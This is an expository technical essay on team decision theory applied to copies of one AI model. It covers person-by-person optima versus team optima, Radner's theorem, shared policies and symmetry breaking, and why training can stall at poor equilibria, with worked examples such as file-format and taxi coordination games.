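# Person-by-person optimality and coordination failure among copies of the same AI

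## What person-by-person optimality means for copies of one model

A team is person-by-person optimal when no member can improve the shared result by changing only their own behaviour. The members might still do far better if they all changed at once. The concept comes from 1950s work on firms and belongs to team theory, the branch of economics and control engineering that studies decision-makers who share one goal but have different information. It fits groups of AI agents closely because developers often put many instances of one model on the same job, with each instance seeing only its own part.

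Suppose two copies of one model each process half of a data set. Each must save its half in format A or format B, and they cannot exchange messages. If both choose A, the halves fit together and the job is worth 10 points. If both choose B, the halves also fit, but the format is clumsier, so the job is worth 6. If they choose different formats, the job is worth nothing.

| | Copy 2 chooses A | Copy 2 chooses B |
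|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| Copy 1 chooses B | 0 | 6 |

Suppose both copies choose B and score 6 points. If only one copy switched to A, the score would fall to 0, so B,B is person-by-person optimal, even though it scores 4 points less than A,A. This is true even if each copy knows the whole table, because B is the right choice as long as the other copy chooses B.

The copies could also randomise. If each independently picks A with probability p, the expected payoff is 10p² + 6(1 − p)². If its partner picks A with probability 3/8, a copy earns 10 × 3/8 = 3.75 by choosing A and 6 × 5/8 = 3.75 by choosing B. Neither copy can then gain by changing alone, so p = 3/8 is also an equilibrium. It is the worst probability the two copies could share, because the expected payoff equals 3.75 + 16(p − 3/8)², which is lowest at p = 3/8.

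Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give an example of the same shape. Two self-driving taxis must choose between two groups of passengers, each so large that it needs both taxis. Tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium, and any small bias that both taxis adopt together improves on it. (The converse is safer: they prove that a local optimum among symmetric policies is always an equilibrium.)

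The formula also shows why small adjustments do not help a pair at B,B. If both copies occasionally choose A, mismatches lower the payoff below 6, and it rises above 6 only when p is greater than 3/4.

### The vocabulary

*Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (Ho and Chu, 1972) defines a *team* as an organisation whose members share a single goal or payoff. The members may know different things. *Team Decision Theory* (Mahajan and Yüksel) also requires them to agree on which actions are possible and how probable each state of the world is.

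A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for everything an agent might observe. In the file-format game the copies observe nothing, so a policy is a value of p. A *shared policy* is a policy that every copy runs. Copies that share a policy can still act differently if their observations, random draws or role labels differ. A *role label* is any signal that differs between copies and that all of them know about, such as an index number or a job title.

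A team's *information structure* specifies what each agent observes and whether one agent's action affects what another observes. The team is static if no agent's action affects what another observes. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) calls a team dynamic if at least one agent's action changes another agent's information. Dynamic teams are usually much harder to analyse, because an action then also works as a message.

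J(γ₁, …, γₙ) is the expected payoff when each member i follows policy γᵢ. A *team optimum* is a list of policies whose J is at least as high as that of every other list the members could follow, given what each can observe. A *person-by-person optimum* only has to have a J at least as high as that of every list that differs from it in one member's policy. Because all members receive the same payoff, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating alone.

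Every team optimum is therefore person-by-person optimal, because if one member could improve on it alone, it would not be the best list. But a person-by-person optimum may not be a team optimum, because the person-by-person test covers only changes by one member at a time. In the file-format game, the team can improve on B,B only if both members change together.

People use the weaker test because it takes less computation. With m agents and s options each, a search over joint choices has to compare up to sᵐ combinations, whereas improving one agent at a time takes s comparisons per agent. For ten agents with three options each, that is 59,049 against 30. Bertsekas (2020), in *Multiagent value iteration algorithms in dynamic programming and reinforcement learning*, develops methods that improve one agent at a time when all agents see the same state, and likens them to optimising a function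 one coordinate at a time. Such a search can stop at a point that no single change improves, even though better points exist. Bertsekas warns that this point may come with no guarantee of quality, and gives an extreme case in which the agents' choices must add up to exactly 1. No agent can change its choice alone without breaking that constraint, so every permitted combination passes the test, including the worst one.

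### Origins in the economics of organisations

Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, introduced the team as "a particularly simple form of organization", a first step towards a scientific treatment of organisations in general. In the same year the Cowles Foundation issued a discussion paper by Radner and Marschak, *Team Decision Problems*, which the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* published in 1962. Gupta and colleagues credit Radner's 1962 paper with showing that in a class of static teams with smooth, strictly convex costs, the person-by-person optimum is unique and is the team optimum, so the trouble described above cannot arise. Emmons and colleagues trace the point that a team optimum is a Nash equilibrium to Marschak and Radner's 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*.

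Economists had long argued that large organisations need decentralised decisions because moving information uses resources. Yet Arrow (1982) pointed out in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* that the procedures they studied still ended in the allocation that a fully informed central planner would have chosen. To account for the resources that communication uses, team theory starts from a fixed amount of it and looks for the best decision rules under that limit.

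Arrow's example has an inferior equilibrium of its own. Several managers each hold a stock of a different resource. A joint product needs equal amounts of every resource, so output equals the smallest contribution, and whatever a manager keeps back earns a lower return elsewhere. Each manager knows only their own stock. Under the best rule, each manager contributes their whole stock up to a ceiling that is the same for everyone.

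If two managers' stocks are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each unit kept back returns 1/4, the best ceiling for both is 1/2 and the expected payoff is 17/48, or about 0.35. If the managers could compare stocks first, both would contribute the smaller of the two amounts, and the expected payoff would rise to 20/48, or about 0.42. If one manager instead uses a ceiling of zero, any contribution from the other earns nothing, so the other's best ceiling is also zero and the expected payoff is 12/48, or 0.25. Any common ceiling from 0 to 3/4 is person-by-person optimal here, but only 1/2 is the team optimum.

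### Three costs

A group of copies can fall short of what full information would allow for three different reasons, and the remedies differ.

The *cost of local information* is the gap between the best result with all observations pooled and the team optimum. Suppose a couple shop separately on the way home and cannot phone each other. One has seen whether there is milk in the fridge, but only the other will pass an open shop. The best rule they can agree on in advance, perhaps "always buy a pint", will sometimes waste a pint. The gap is never negative, since extra information cannot hurt a team that uses it optimally, but it can be zero. In one example by Mahajan and Yüksel, there are three possible states of the world, and each of two decision-makers cannot tell a different pair of states apart, yet their best rules do as well as they could with full information.

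The *cost of sharing one policy* is the gap between the team optimum and the best result the copies can reach with a single policy. When a phone call drops, one person should ring back and the other should wait. If both follow the rule "ring back", both get an engaged tone, and if both follow "wait", nobody calls. If each tosses a coin to decide, they succeed half the time. A role label closes this gap because both people can follow the same rule, "whoever placed the call rings back", and still act differently. *Symmetry breaking* means getting identical agents to take different actions, for example through labels, randomness, timing or communication.

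The *loss from the wrong equilibrium* is the difference in performance between the best shared policy and the one the copies settled on. Similarly, an office may stay on a messaging app that everyone dislikes because anyone who left alone would be worse off.

| | Information pooled | Team optimum | Best shared policy | Settled on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File formats, both choose B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
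| Dropped call, no labels, both ring back | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two resource managers, ceiling of zero | 20/48 | 17/48 | 17/48 | 12/48 |

In the file-format game, the whole 4-point loss comes from the two copies being in the wrong equilibrium. An agreed default would fix this, but better sensors or distinct labels would not help.

Experiments rarely separate these losses so clearly. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, built decision problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents and identified for each a minimal set of facts that together settle the answer. Across eight language models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower when those facts were split among different agents than when one model held them all. Local information can't account for the whole drop, because the agents could message one another and some of the loss must come from facts they failed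 to ask for or pass on. The last column of the table needs similar care with real agents, which may not have reached any equilibrium.

### What changes when the members are copies

The analysis so far applies to any team, whether or not its members are copies of one another. Marschak's teams were people in firms, and a manager who wanted to move such a team from B,B to A,A would have to persuade each person. A developer can change every copy of a model together by editing one prompt or retraining one set of weights. The instruction "Always use format A" takes the pair from 6 points to 10 in one step. A careless update can also move a thousand copies to a worse convention at once. A shared policy makes the person-by-person test slightly artificial, because the test has one copy change its policy while the others keep theirs, which a shared policy does not allow.

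Copies also make correlated mistakes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured how often three copies of a model misread the same teammate. A single copy was wrong 32% of the time for the weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, and 11% for the stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5. All three copies were wrong together 16% of the time for the weaker model and 9% for the stronger one, compared with the 3.4% and 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. When one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong half the time for the weaker model and about four times in five for the stronger one.

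The effect of shared errors depends on the job. Take two judgements, each wrong 20% of the time. If the job fails only when both are wrong, as when one copy checks another, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If one wrong judgement is enough to make the job fail, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones, so shared errors help. Mixing in other models removes only some of the shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are also correlated between different models, with higher correlation among accurate models and among those from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

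Copies also tend to make the same choices. This helps when they need to match but is harmful when they need to spread out, as when parallel coding agents all fix the same bug. Even when copies need to match, they may not. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes games in which one language model plays both sides in different roles. The two instances do not reliably settle on the same convention, as they should if the model had a stable sense of which one is "natural", and each tends to justify its own pick as the only natural choice.

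All of this assumes one common payoff. Copies of a model often work for different users, so they may not be a team even if they share every weight. Suppose the first copy's user gets 10 from A,A and 6 from B,B, while the second copy's user gets 6 and 10. Neither outcome is a coordination failure, because the users rank the two outcomes differently. *Roy Radner and incentive theory* (Maskin, 2001) draws the line between team theory and incentive theory here. Team theory commonly assumes shared objectives, while much of the interest of incentive theory comes from agents who want different things. When objectives differ, a person-by-person optimum is still well defined, as an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but a team optimum is not defined until someone decides how much each user's interests should count.

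## Two noisy estimators: a team in which individual optimality is enough

Some teams cannot get stuck in the way that the two copies in the file-format game did. Suppose two copies of a model each control one heating and cooling unit in the same hall. The temperature needs to change by x degrees, where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Copy i has its own thermometer, which gives a reading yᵢ = x + wᵢ. The errors w₁ and w₂ are independent of x and of each other, and they are also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Neither copy sees the other's reading. Copy i chooses a change uᵢ, the two changes add up, and the team pays

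(u₁ + u₂ − x)² + u₁² + u₂².

The first term is the penalty for missing the target, and the other two stand for the energy that each unit uses.

If copy 1 were alone, it would minimise (u₁ − x)² + u₁². Half the variance of its reading is error, so its best estimate of x, written E[x | y₁], is y₁/2. Its best change is half that estimate, y₁/4. If both copies follow this rule, their combined change is too large, and the expected cost is 0.625.

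Copy 1 does better if it allows for its partner. Hold copy 2's rule fixed and set the derivative of the expected cost with respect to u₁ to zero:

2u₁ = E[x | y₁] − E[u₂ | y₁].

One candidate is uᵢ = a·yᵢ for both copies. Copy 1's best estimate of y₂ is also y₁/2, because the errors are independent. The condition becomes 2a = 1/2 − a/2, so a = 1/5. The expected cost under this rule is 10a² − 4a + 1, which is 0.600 at a = 1/5.

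Given both readings, the best estimate of x is (y₁ + y₂)/3. Each unit should supply a third of that estimate, which gives an expected cost of 5/9.

| Rule for each copy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.000 |
| Act as if alone: yᵢ/4 | 0.625 |
| Person-by-person optimum: yᵢ/5 | 0.600 |
| Readings pooled: (y₁ + y₂)/9 | 0.556 |

Having only local information therefore raises the team's expected loss by 0.044. If both copies used yᵢ/4, either could do better by switching to 3yᵢ/16. If they take turns improving, their multipliers are 1/4, 3/16, 13/64 and so on, and each step cuts the distance to 1/5 by three quarters.

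### Radner's theorem

So far yᵢ/5 has beaten only other linear rules. To compare it with every possible rule, let dᵢ be the difference between what copy i does under some other rule and yᵢ/5. The expected cost then rises by exactly

E[(d₁ + d₂)² + d₁² + d₂²].

The terms with a single d drop out because of the person-by-person condition. The remaining terms form a sum of squares, so no other pair of rules, linear or curved, does as well.

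Radner's 1962 theorem extends this to a large class of static teams. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, list its conditions:

- The cost is a convex and differentiable function of all the members' actions taken together.
- The expected cost has a lower bound.
- The expected cost is "locally finite" at the policies in question, which roughly means that it stays finite when members alter their rules slightly.
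- The policies are stationary: given what a member observed, a small change in its action has no first-order effect on the expected cost.

Policies that meet these conditions are a team optimum. A straight path leads from the stationary policies to any other list of policies, with all members changing at once. Because the cost is smooth, the slope at the start of the path is the sum of the slopes from each member changing alone, and stationarity makes each of those zero. Because the cost is convex, the slope never decreases along the path, so the cost never falls below its starting value.

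A kink breaks the first step. Suppose two copies each pick a number without observing anything, and the cost is

3|u₁ − u₂| + (u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − 1)².

This function is strictly convex, and its minimum is 0, reached when both copies choose 1. If both choose 0, its value is 2, yet neither copy can lower it alone. A copy that moves up by a small amount h lowers its own term by about 2h but raises the mismatch term by 3h. If both moved up by h together, the total would fall by about 4h. Any common number from −0.5 to 2.5 is person-by-person optimal. Arrow's resource managers had the same problem, because an output equal to the smallest contribution has a kink where the contributions match.

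The file-format game doesn't meet the theorem's convexity condition. If the copies choose A with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is 10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q), which is smooth. But halfway between B,B and A,A the payoff is 4, and the condition requires at least 8, the average of the payoffs at those two points.

Kinked problems can still be tractable if one solves for all the rules together. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959) gives an example in which the payoff consists of flat pieces and linear programming finds the optimal rules. However, *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general static team problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method solves every case.

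The local finiteness condition rules out some useful applications, and Krainak, Speyer and Marcus later relaxed it. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2017) gives one version of their replacement condition. For any alternative policies with a finite expected cost, the derivative of the cost with respect to each member's action, multiplied by the change in that action, must have a finite expectation. A stationary policy is then still a team optimum, and it is the only one if the cost is strictly convex. According to Gupta and colleagues, the work by Krainak and colleagues also extended Radner's result to exponential costs, which penalise large errors very heavily.

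### When one copy's action changes what another sees

The two thermometers form a static team. Suppose instead that copy 1 acts first and its unit warms the air around copy 2's thermometer, so that copy 2 reads z = y₂ + u₁. If copy 2 also has copy 1's reading and knows copy 1's rule, it can work out u₁ and subtract it from z.

Ho and Chu studied teams of this kind, called *partially nested*, in which any member whose observations are affected by another's action also knows whatever the other knew. Copy 1 then has no reason to distort its action to send a signal, because copy 2 already has the information. For linear observations, normal noise and quadratic costs, they converted such teams into static ones and used Radner's theorem to show that the best rules are linear. In the heating example, copy 1 should choose y₁/6 and copy 2 y₂/6 + y₁/12. The expected cost is 0.583, between the results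 for separate and pooled readings. Without partial nesting, linear rules can do badly, as in Witsenhausen's counterexample, where two controllers can get stuck at a cost almost six times the best known.

The conversion changes what it means to hold copy 2's rule fixed while copy 1 departs from its own. Copy 2's rule is y₂/6 + y₁/12 in terms of the corrected reading and z/6 + y₁/18 in terms of the raw one. The two versions give identical actions as long as copy 1 keeps to its rule. But if copy 1 adds an extra degree, the raw version makes copy 2 add an extra sixth of a degree, while the corrected version leaves copy 2's action unchanged.

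This does not change which lists of rules are team optima, because every list in the dynamic team has an equally good counterpart in the static team. It can matter a great deal for person-by-person optima. Suppose copy 2 in the file-format game can see copy 1's choice, and copy 1 chooses B. If copy 2's rule is "match copy 1", copy 1 can switch to A and raise the score from 6 to 10. If copy 2's rule is "always choose B", the result is the same as long as copy 1 chooses B, but neither copy can raise the score above 6 by changing only its own rule.

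Sanjari, Başar and Yüksel (2021), in *Isomorphism Properties of Optimality and Equilibrium Solutions under Equivalent Information Structure Transformations*, give an example with continuous actions. The second member observes w + u₁, where w is random, and the cost is (u₁ − u₂ + w)² − αu₁², with α between 0 and 1. Suppose the members choose u₁ = 0 and u₂ = w. In the static version, u₂ stays at w if the first member deviates, so the cost is (1 − α)u₁² and 0 is the best choice. In the dynamic version, the second member's rule is to repeat its observation, so u₂ becomes w + u₁. The cost is then −αu₁², which the first member can lower without limit. In a second example, person-by-person optimality holds in the dynamic version but not in the static one. They also prove that stationary and person-by-person optimal policies carry over between the versions if the cost is convex and smooth and each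 member's action depends on earlier actions only linearly, as in the heating example.

Witsenhausen's own method of reduction avoids the problem. It changes the probabilities so that observations no longer depend on actions, and multiplies the cost by a correction factor. Each member's rule stays the same function of the same observation, and Sanjari and colleagues prove that the reduction preserves both person-by-person optima and team optima. The method always works when the set of possible observations is countable, as it is when the observations are text sent from one copy to another. However, the correction factor can make a convex cost non-convex, and then Radner's theorem no longer applies.

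### When one shared policy loses nothing

Both copies in the original heating example ended up with the same rule, although nothing required them to. Suppose instead that copy 1 used 2y₁/5 and copy 2 did nothing. The expected cost would be 0.84, and it would be the same if they swapped roles. If each copy used the average of its rules in the two roles, which is yᵢ/5, the expected cost would be no higher than 0.84 because the expected cost is convex, and it works out to 0.600.

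Sanjari and Yüksel (2021), in *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Their Mean-Field Limit*, use the same averaging argument for any finite number of members. They require:

- a convex set of actions, so that a mixture of two allowed actions is also allowed;
- the same information structure for every member;
- private uncertainties, such as measurement errors, that are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when members trade places;
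- a cost that also stays the same when members trade places;
- observations that are independent across members, given each member's own circumstances and the earlier events that affect it;
- an expected cost that is convex in the policies.

For any list of policies, there is then a single policy that does at least as well when every member uses it. Requiring members to share one policy therefore doesn't reduce how well the team can do, and role labels wouldn't improve it.

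When the thermometers differ in accuracy, the two copies should use different rules. If copy 2's thermometer has an error variance of 3, the best rules are 7y₁/31 for copy 1 and 3y₂/31 for copy 2, with an expected cost of 0.677. If the copies cannot tell which thermometer they have, the best linear rule they can share is yᵢ/7, with an expected cost of 0.714. A label identifying the worse thermometer would let a single policy bring the expected cost back to 0.677.

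Without convexity, even identical members may need to act differently. In the dropped call, for example, no action halfway between ringing and waiting is useful. Yüksel and Saldi show that in a static team whose members can use different rules, a shared random draw cannot improve on the best fixed rules, because it only averages over lists of rules that were already available. But if all members must use the same policy, private coin tosses can partly replace labels by letting them act differently.

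In *Optimality of Independently Randomized Symmetric Policies for Exchangeable Stochastic Teams*, Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2020) prove that having every member randomise independently by the same rule is enough in very large *mean-field* teams, where members affect one another only through averages. In one example, members observe nothing and each choose 0 or 1, and the cost is the squared distance between the average choice and 1/2. Half the team should choose 0 and the other half 1, which makes the cost zero. If all follow the same rule without randomising, they make the same choice and the cost is 1/4. If each tosses a fair coin, the expected cost for N members is 1/(4N), which is 0.125 for two members and 0.0025 for a hundred.

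For static teams, their general result requires that:

- the team's cost is the average of a term for each member that depends on the state of the world, that member's action and the average action;
- this term is continuous in both the action and the average;
- the set of actions is closed and bounded;
- the members' observations are independent and identically distributed once the relevant state of the world is given, and satisfy a technical condition that always holds for countable observations.

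With infinitely many members, it is then optimal for all of them to use the same policy with independent private randomness. If the cost is also bounded, such a policy comes arbitrarily close to the team optimum in a large enough finite team. The paper extends both results to dynamic teams under further continuity and independence conditions, and *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits* (Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel, 2024) extends them to continuous time.

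The averaging condition excludes many practical jobs. If exactly one copy must send an email, a second email does as much harm in a team of a thousand as in a team of two.

### Why large teams have many poor equilibria

Copies that improve their choices one at a time may never find a good shared policy, even if one exists. Suppose 100 copies each choose a file format, and the team's score is the average payoff over all pairs of copies, with the same payoffs as in the two-copy game. If everyone uses B, the score is 6. If one copy switches to A, the score falls to 5.88, and at least 76 copies have to switch before it rises above 6.

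Each copy belongs to only 2% of the pairs, so it can raise the score by at most 0.2 by changing its own format. Every assignment of formats is therefore within 0.2 of person-by-person optimal, although the scores range from 3.71 to 10. If the measured score varies by more than 0.2 from run to run, a copy that tries a different format will have trouble telling whether the change helped.

When the cost is an average over infinitely many members, changes by finitely many of them do not affect it, as Sanjari and Yüksel point out in their 2018 paper. If the cost is also bounded and continuous, every list of policies, even the worst, is person-by-person optimal.

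Even when the cost is convex and Radner's theorem applies, a copy may gain little by improving its rule alone. Suppose the heating example has 100 copies, and the cost is the squared difference between their average change and x, plus the average of their squared changes. If all of them do nothing, the expected cost is 1. The theorem still applies, so doing nothing is not person-by-person optimal, but one copy acting alone can lower the expected cost by at most 0.005. If all the copies adopted the best shared rule together, they would lower it by 0.33.

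## Two self-driving taxis: why training a shared policy can stop short of the best

Unlike two heating rules, "drive home" and "drive to work" have no sensible average. When copies choose between separate options like these, training can leave a shared policy well short of what the team could achieve, because the problem lacks the convexity that prevented this for the heating units.

Emmons and colleagues consider two identical self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The team earns 2, the optimum, if the taxis take different groups, and 1 if they choose the same group. If both taxis run the same policy, which picks the work trip with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p). This peaks at 1.5 when p = 1/2, so the best shared policy is for each taxi to toss a coin, which leaves the team 0.5 below the optimum.

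To see what happens around the coin toss, let Auto choose work with probability p and Mobile with probability q. The expected payoff is

1.5 − 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

If one taxi tosses a fair coin, the second term is zero whatever the other taxi does, so when both toss one, neither can improve the result alone. The payoff falls if both lean towards the same trip and rises if they lean, even slightly, towards different trips. Training that keeps p and q equal rules out leaning towards different trips, so it stops at the coin toss.

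In the earlier version, where each group needs both taxis, the team earns 1 if the taxis match and 0 if they don't. The expected payoff is therefore 0.5 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2). Because the sign of the product term is reversed, training moves away from the coin toss.

A role label such as "Auto takes the work trip" recovers the missing 0.5 in the original game. The label does not have to identify every copy. In another example by Emmons and colleagues, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. The guests at each corner can reach the butler there and the two at neighbouring corners. The team scores 2 for each group of guests that can get both food and drink, 1 for each that can get only drink, and 0 for each that can't get drink. If all four butlers share one policy, each should hold drink with probability 0.59, and the expected total is 6.63. If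 each butler also knows which diagonal it stands on, one diagonal can hold food and the other drink, for a total of 8.

Private observations can partly replace a label. Suppose two robots arrive at a resource that only one can use. Each knows only whether its own need is high, which makes the resource worth 6, or low, which makes it worth 4, and the two are equally likely. If both robots act cautiously, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource, and if both are, they destroy it. With pooled information, the team can earn 5.5 on average. Without it, the best the team can do is 5.25, with one robot always cautious and the other aggressive only when its need is high. The best shared policy is to be aggressive with probability 1/6 when need is high and never when it is low, which earns 5.04. (The paper gives 4.28, because its sum values the resource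 at 4 whenever both robots are cautious.) Relying on local information therefore lowers the average by 0.25, and sharing one policy lowers it by another 0.21.

### Why a local optimum is an equilibrium

A shared policy is a local optimum if no sufficiently small change, made by every copy at once, raises the expected payoff. Emmons and colleagues prove that in a team of interchangeable members, every such policy is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no copy can raise the expected payoff by changing its own policy alone, however large the change.

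The proof is by contradiction. Suppose n copies share a policy with expected payoff J, and one copy could raise the payoff to J + g by always taking some action a. Now let every copy switch to action a with a small probability ε and otherwise follow the old policy. The copies draw independently, so there are three cases:

- With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, no copy switches, and the expected payoff is J.
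- With probability nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, exactly one copy switches. Because the copies are interchangeable, it does not matter which one, and the expected payoff is J + g.
- Otherwise several copies switch at once. This might be disastrous, but its probability is at most n(n − 1)ε²/2.

Halving ε roughly halves the chance of a single switch but quarters the chance of several. If ε is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from multiple switches. The small change by everyone then improves the result, so the old policy was not a local optimum.

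Suppose a team of ten copies gains 1 point if exactly one copy switches but loses 100 points if two or more do. If ε is 1%, exactly one copy switches 9.1% of the time and two or more switch 0.43% of the time, so the team loses about a third of a point on average. If ε is 0.1%, those chances fall to 0.99% and 0.0045%, and the team gains about 0.005 points on average.

Radner's theorem also relies on the first-order effects of small changes adding up. Its convexity condition rules out better points further away. Without that condition, the guarantee covers only changes by one copy.

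The theorem extends to teams with several kinds of members, as long as those that share a policy can trade places without affecting the payoff. It also holds approximately when each member's payoff is within δ of the common payoff, in which case no copy can gain more than 2δ by changing alone.

### Retraining one copy cannot help

Suppose a developer trains shared weights to a local optimum and then keeps training just one copy. By the theorem, this cannot raise the payoff, which can rise only if at least two copies change.

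In the taxi game, the two taxis can change their policies one after the other. If Auto switches to always choosing work, the payoff stays at 1.5, but Mobile can then raise it to 2 by always choosing home. A developer who keeps only changes that improve the score would reject Auto's switch and never reach a payoff of 2.

Training separate weights from the start also works here. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Fu, Yu and colleagues analyse the "XOR game", which is the taxi game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. They prove that a shared policy earns at most half of the maximum, whereas gradient training with a separate policy for each agent can reach the maximum. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the best shared policy becomes exponentially worse than the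 team optimum as the number of agents grows.

Copies can keep one set of weights if they receive something that tells them apart. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) had each agent draw a random number and broadcast it. When choosing an action, each agent ignored any agent with a lower number, so the numbers acted as temporary labels. This raised success on the XOR game from about 0.5 to 1.0 with the weights still shared. Noise without the ordering did not help in tests based on the game StarCraft, where agents with ordinary random dropout instead won no matches. But even with the labels, a policy trained with two agents on a three-action version of the XOR game failed when a third agent was added.

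### When small joint changes help

A small coordinated change can improve the coin-tossing taxis' payoff. If Auto raises its probability of choosing work by 0.1 and Mobile raises its probability of choosing home by 0.1, the payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.52. Some other local optima cannot be improved this way. According to a second theorem by Emmons and colleagues, a shared local optimum in a non-degenerate game remains a local optimum when copies can change their policies differently if and only if it is deterministic.

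If the policy is deterministic, a copy that occasionally departs from it alone lowers the payoff in proportion to how often it does so. Two copies depart together much more rarely, so any benefit from joint departures can't make up for these losses. If the policy randomises, a single copy can shift probability towards actions it already uses without lowering the payoff. Some combination of those actions gives a higher payoff than the average, so the copies can do better by shifting slightly towards it together.

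"Non-degenerate" excludes certain ties. At a deterministic equilibrium, at most one copy may be indifferent between its action and another, and at a randomising equilibrium the random draws must affect the payoff. To see why ties matter, suppose two copies earn 1 whenever either picks a safe option, slightly more than 1 if one picks b and the other c, and −10 if both pick b or both pick c. The best shared policy is deterministic and always picks the safe option. But the payoff stays at 1 if only one copy switches, so the pair gains if one occasionally picks b and the other occasionally picks c.

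Small disturbances can also badly damage a randomising policy. Suppose each taxi's owner very slightly prefers the home trip. If the other taxi is flipping a fair coin, both trips are equally good for the team, so each taxi now picks home, and the payoff drops from 1.5 to 1. Emmons and colleagues simulated this kind of failure in randomly generated games whose best shared policy randomised. They changed each player's payoffs by a tiny amount in the most harmful way and let all players respond at once. The expected payoff fell by 56% to 90% on average, depending on the size of the game.

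### Ten robots and a better plan they cannot reach

Deterministic policies are more robust, but that also makes it harder for training to move away from them. In an example by Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose a, b or c. They earn 1 if all choose a, slightly more (say 1.1) if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise.

With labels, the robots can carry out this plan every time. Without labels, their best chance is for each to choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise. This gives exactly one b only 39% of the time, so the expected payoff is 0.43. The best shared policy is always to choose a, and it would still be the best if the other plan paid 2.5.

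Once all ten robots choose a, any robot that switches alone reduces the payoff to zero. The policy is deterministic, and small changes to all the robots' behavior at once don't improve on it. The robots can reach 1.1 only if all ten stop choosing a together.

Training might not even find the policy of always choosing a. The policy that succeeds 39% of the time is also a local optimum, because an occasional a ruins the combination of one b and nine c's, and all ten robots almost never choose a at once. Only 11 of the 59,049 possible combinations earn any reward, and 10 of those have one b and nine c's. If all three actions start out equally likely, following the exact gradient leads to this local optimum, which earns 0.43 on average. The robots then lose 0.1 because they share one policy and another 0.57 because they settled on the wrong equilibrium.

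### How often training finds the best shared policy

To measure how common these problems are, Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a suite of programs that generate test games. They generated 100 games of each type for every combination of two to five players and two to five actions. In the *random games*, each payoff was a random number between −100 and 100. In the *coordination games*, payoffs were between 0 and 100 if all players chose the same action, and between −100 and 0 otherwise.

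They searched each game for a good shared policy with two methods, running each method ten times from random starting points. One was a standard numerical optimiser. The other, *replicator dynamics*, simulates a population in which actions become more common when they do better than average. Finding the true best shared policy is NP-hard, so they compared each run with the best of the 20 runs on that game.

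In 36% to 60% of the random games, depending on their size, the best policy found was randomised and therefore unstable. It was never randomised in the coordination games.

Single runs found the best solution up to 93% of the time in small random games, but as little as 24% of the time in coordination games with five players and five actions. That is only slightly better than the 20% success rate of picking one of the five actions at random as the convention. The team optimum in coordination games is a shared policy, so every failure comes from reaching the wrong equilibrium. Training can also reach the wrong equilibrium in the file-format game, where it reaches A,A only if the random starting value of p is greater than 3/8.

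The best of ten runs found the optimal solution at least 87% of the time. This is close to what independent attempts would give, since a method that works a quarter of the time has a 94% chance of working at least once in ten tries. But restarting training takes far more compute for a large language model than for a policy in a game with five actions.

Better algorithms probably can't remove the difficulty. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding an equilibrium that respects a team's symmetries is as hard as the general problem of finding a point where gradient descent stops. Gradient descent is therefore essentially the best general method, barring a breakthrough in complexity theory. The paper's proof uses teams of five, and *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (Ghosh and Hollender,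 2024) proves the same hardness for two players. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) builds on the two-player problem to show that finding an equilibrium is equally hard when a team of two faces an adversary.

These results concern very precise solutions. With a coarser tolerance, gradient descent finds an approximate equilibrium in a two-player team in polynomial time, as Ghosh and Hollender point out, though this equilibrium may be poor. If copies can use different policies and the full payoff table is available, finding the team optimum only requires looking up the largest entry.

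Developers often try to avoid poor local optima by rewarding randomness during training, so that a policy does not commit too early. Suppose training in the file-format game maximises the payoff plus eight times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Training then ends at p = 0.885 from any starting point. If each copy afterwards always picks its more likely format, the pair earns the full 10 points.

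This does not always work. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, for teams that act over several steps, a large enough entropy bonus makes training converge to a single policy that respects all the symmetries of the problem. In the two environments tested, that policy performed extremely poorly, even with its randomness removed.

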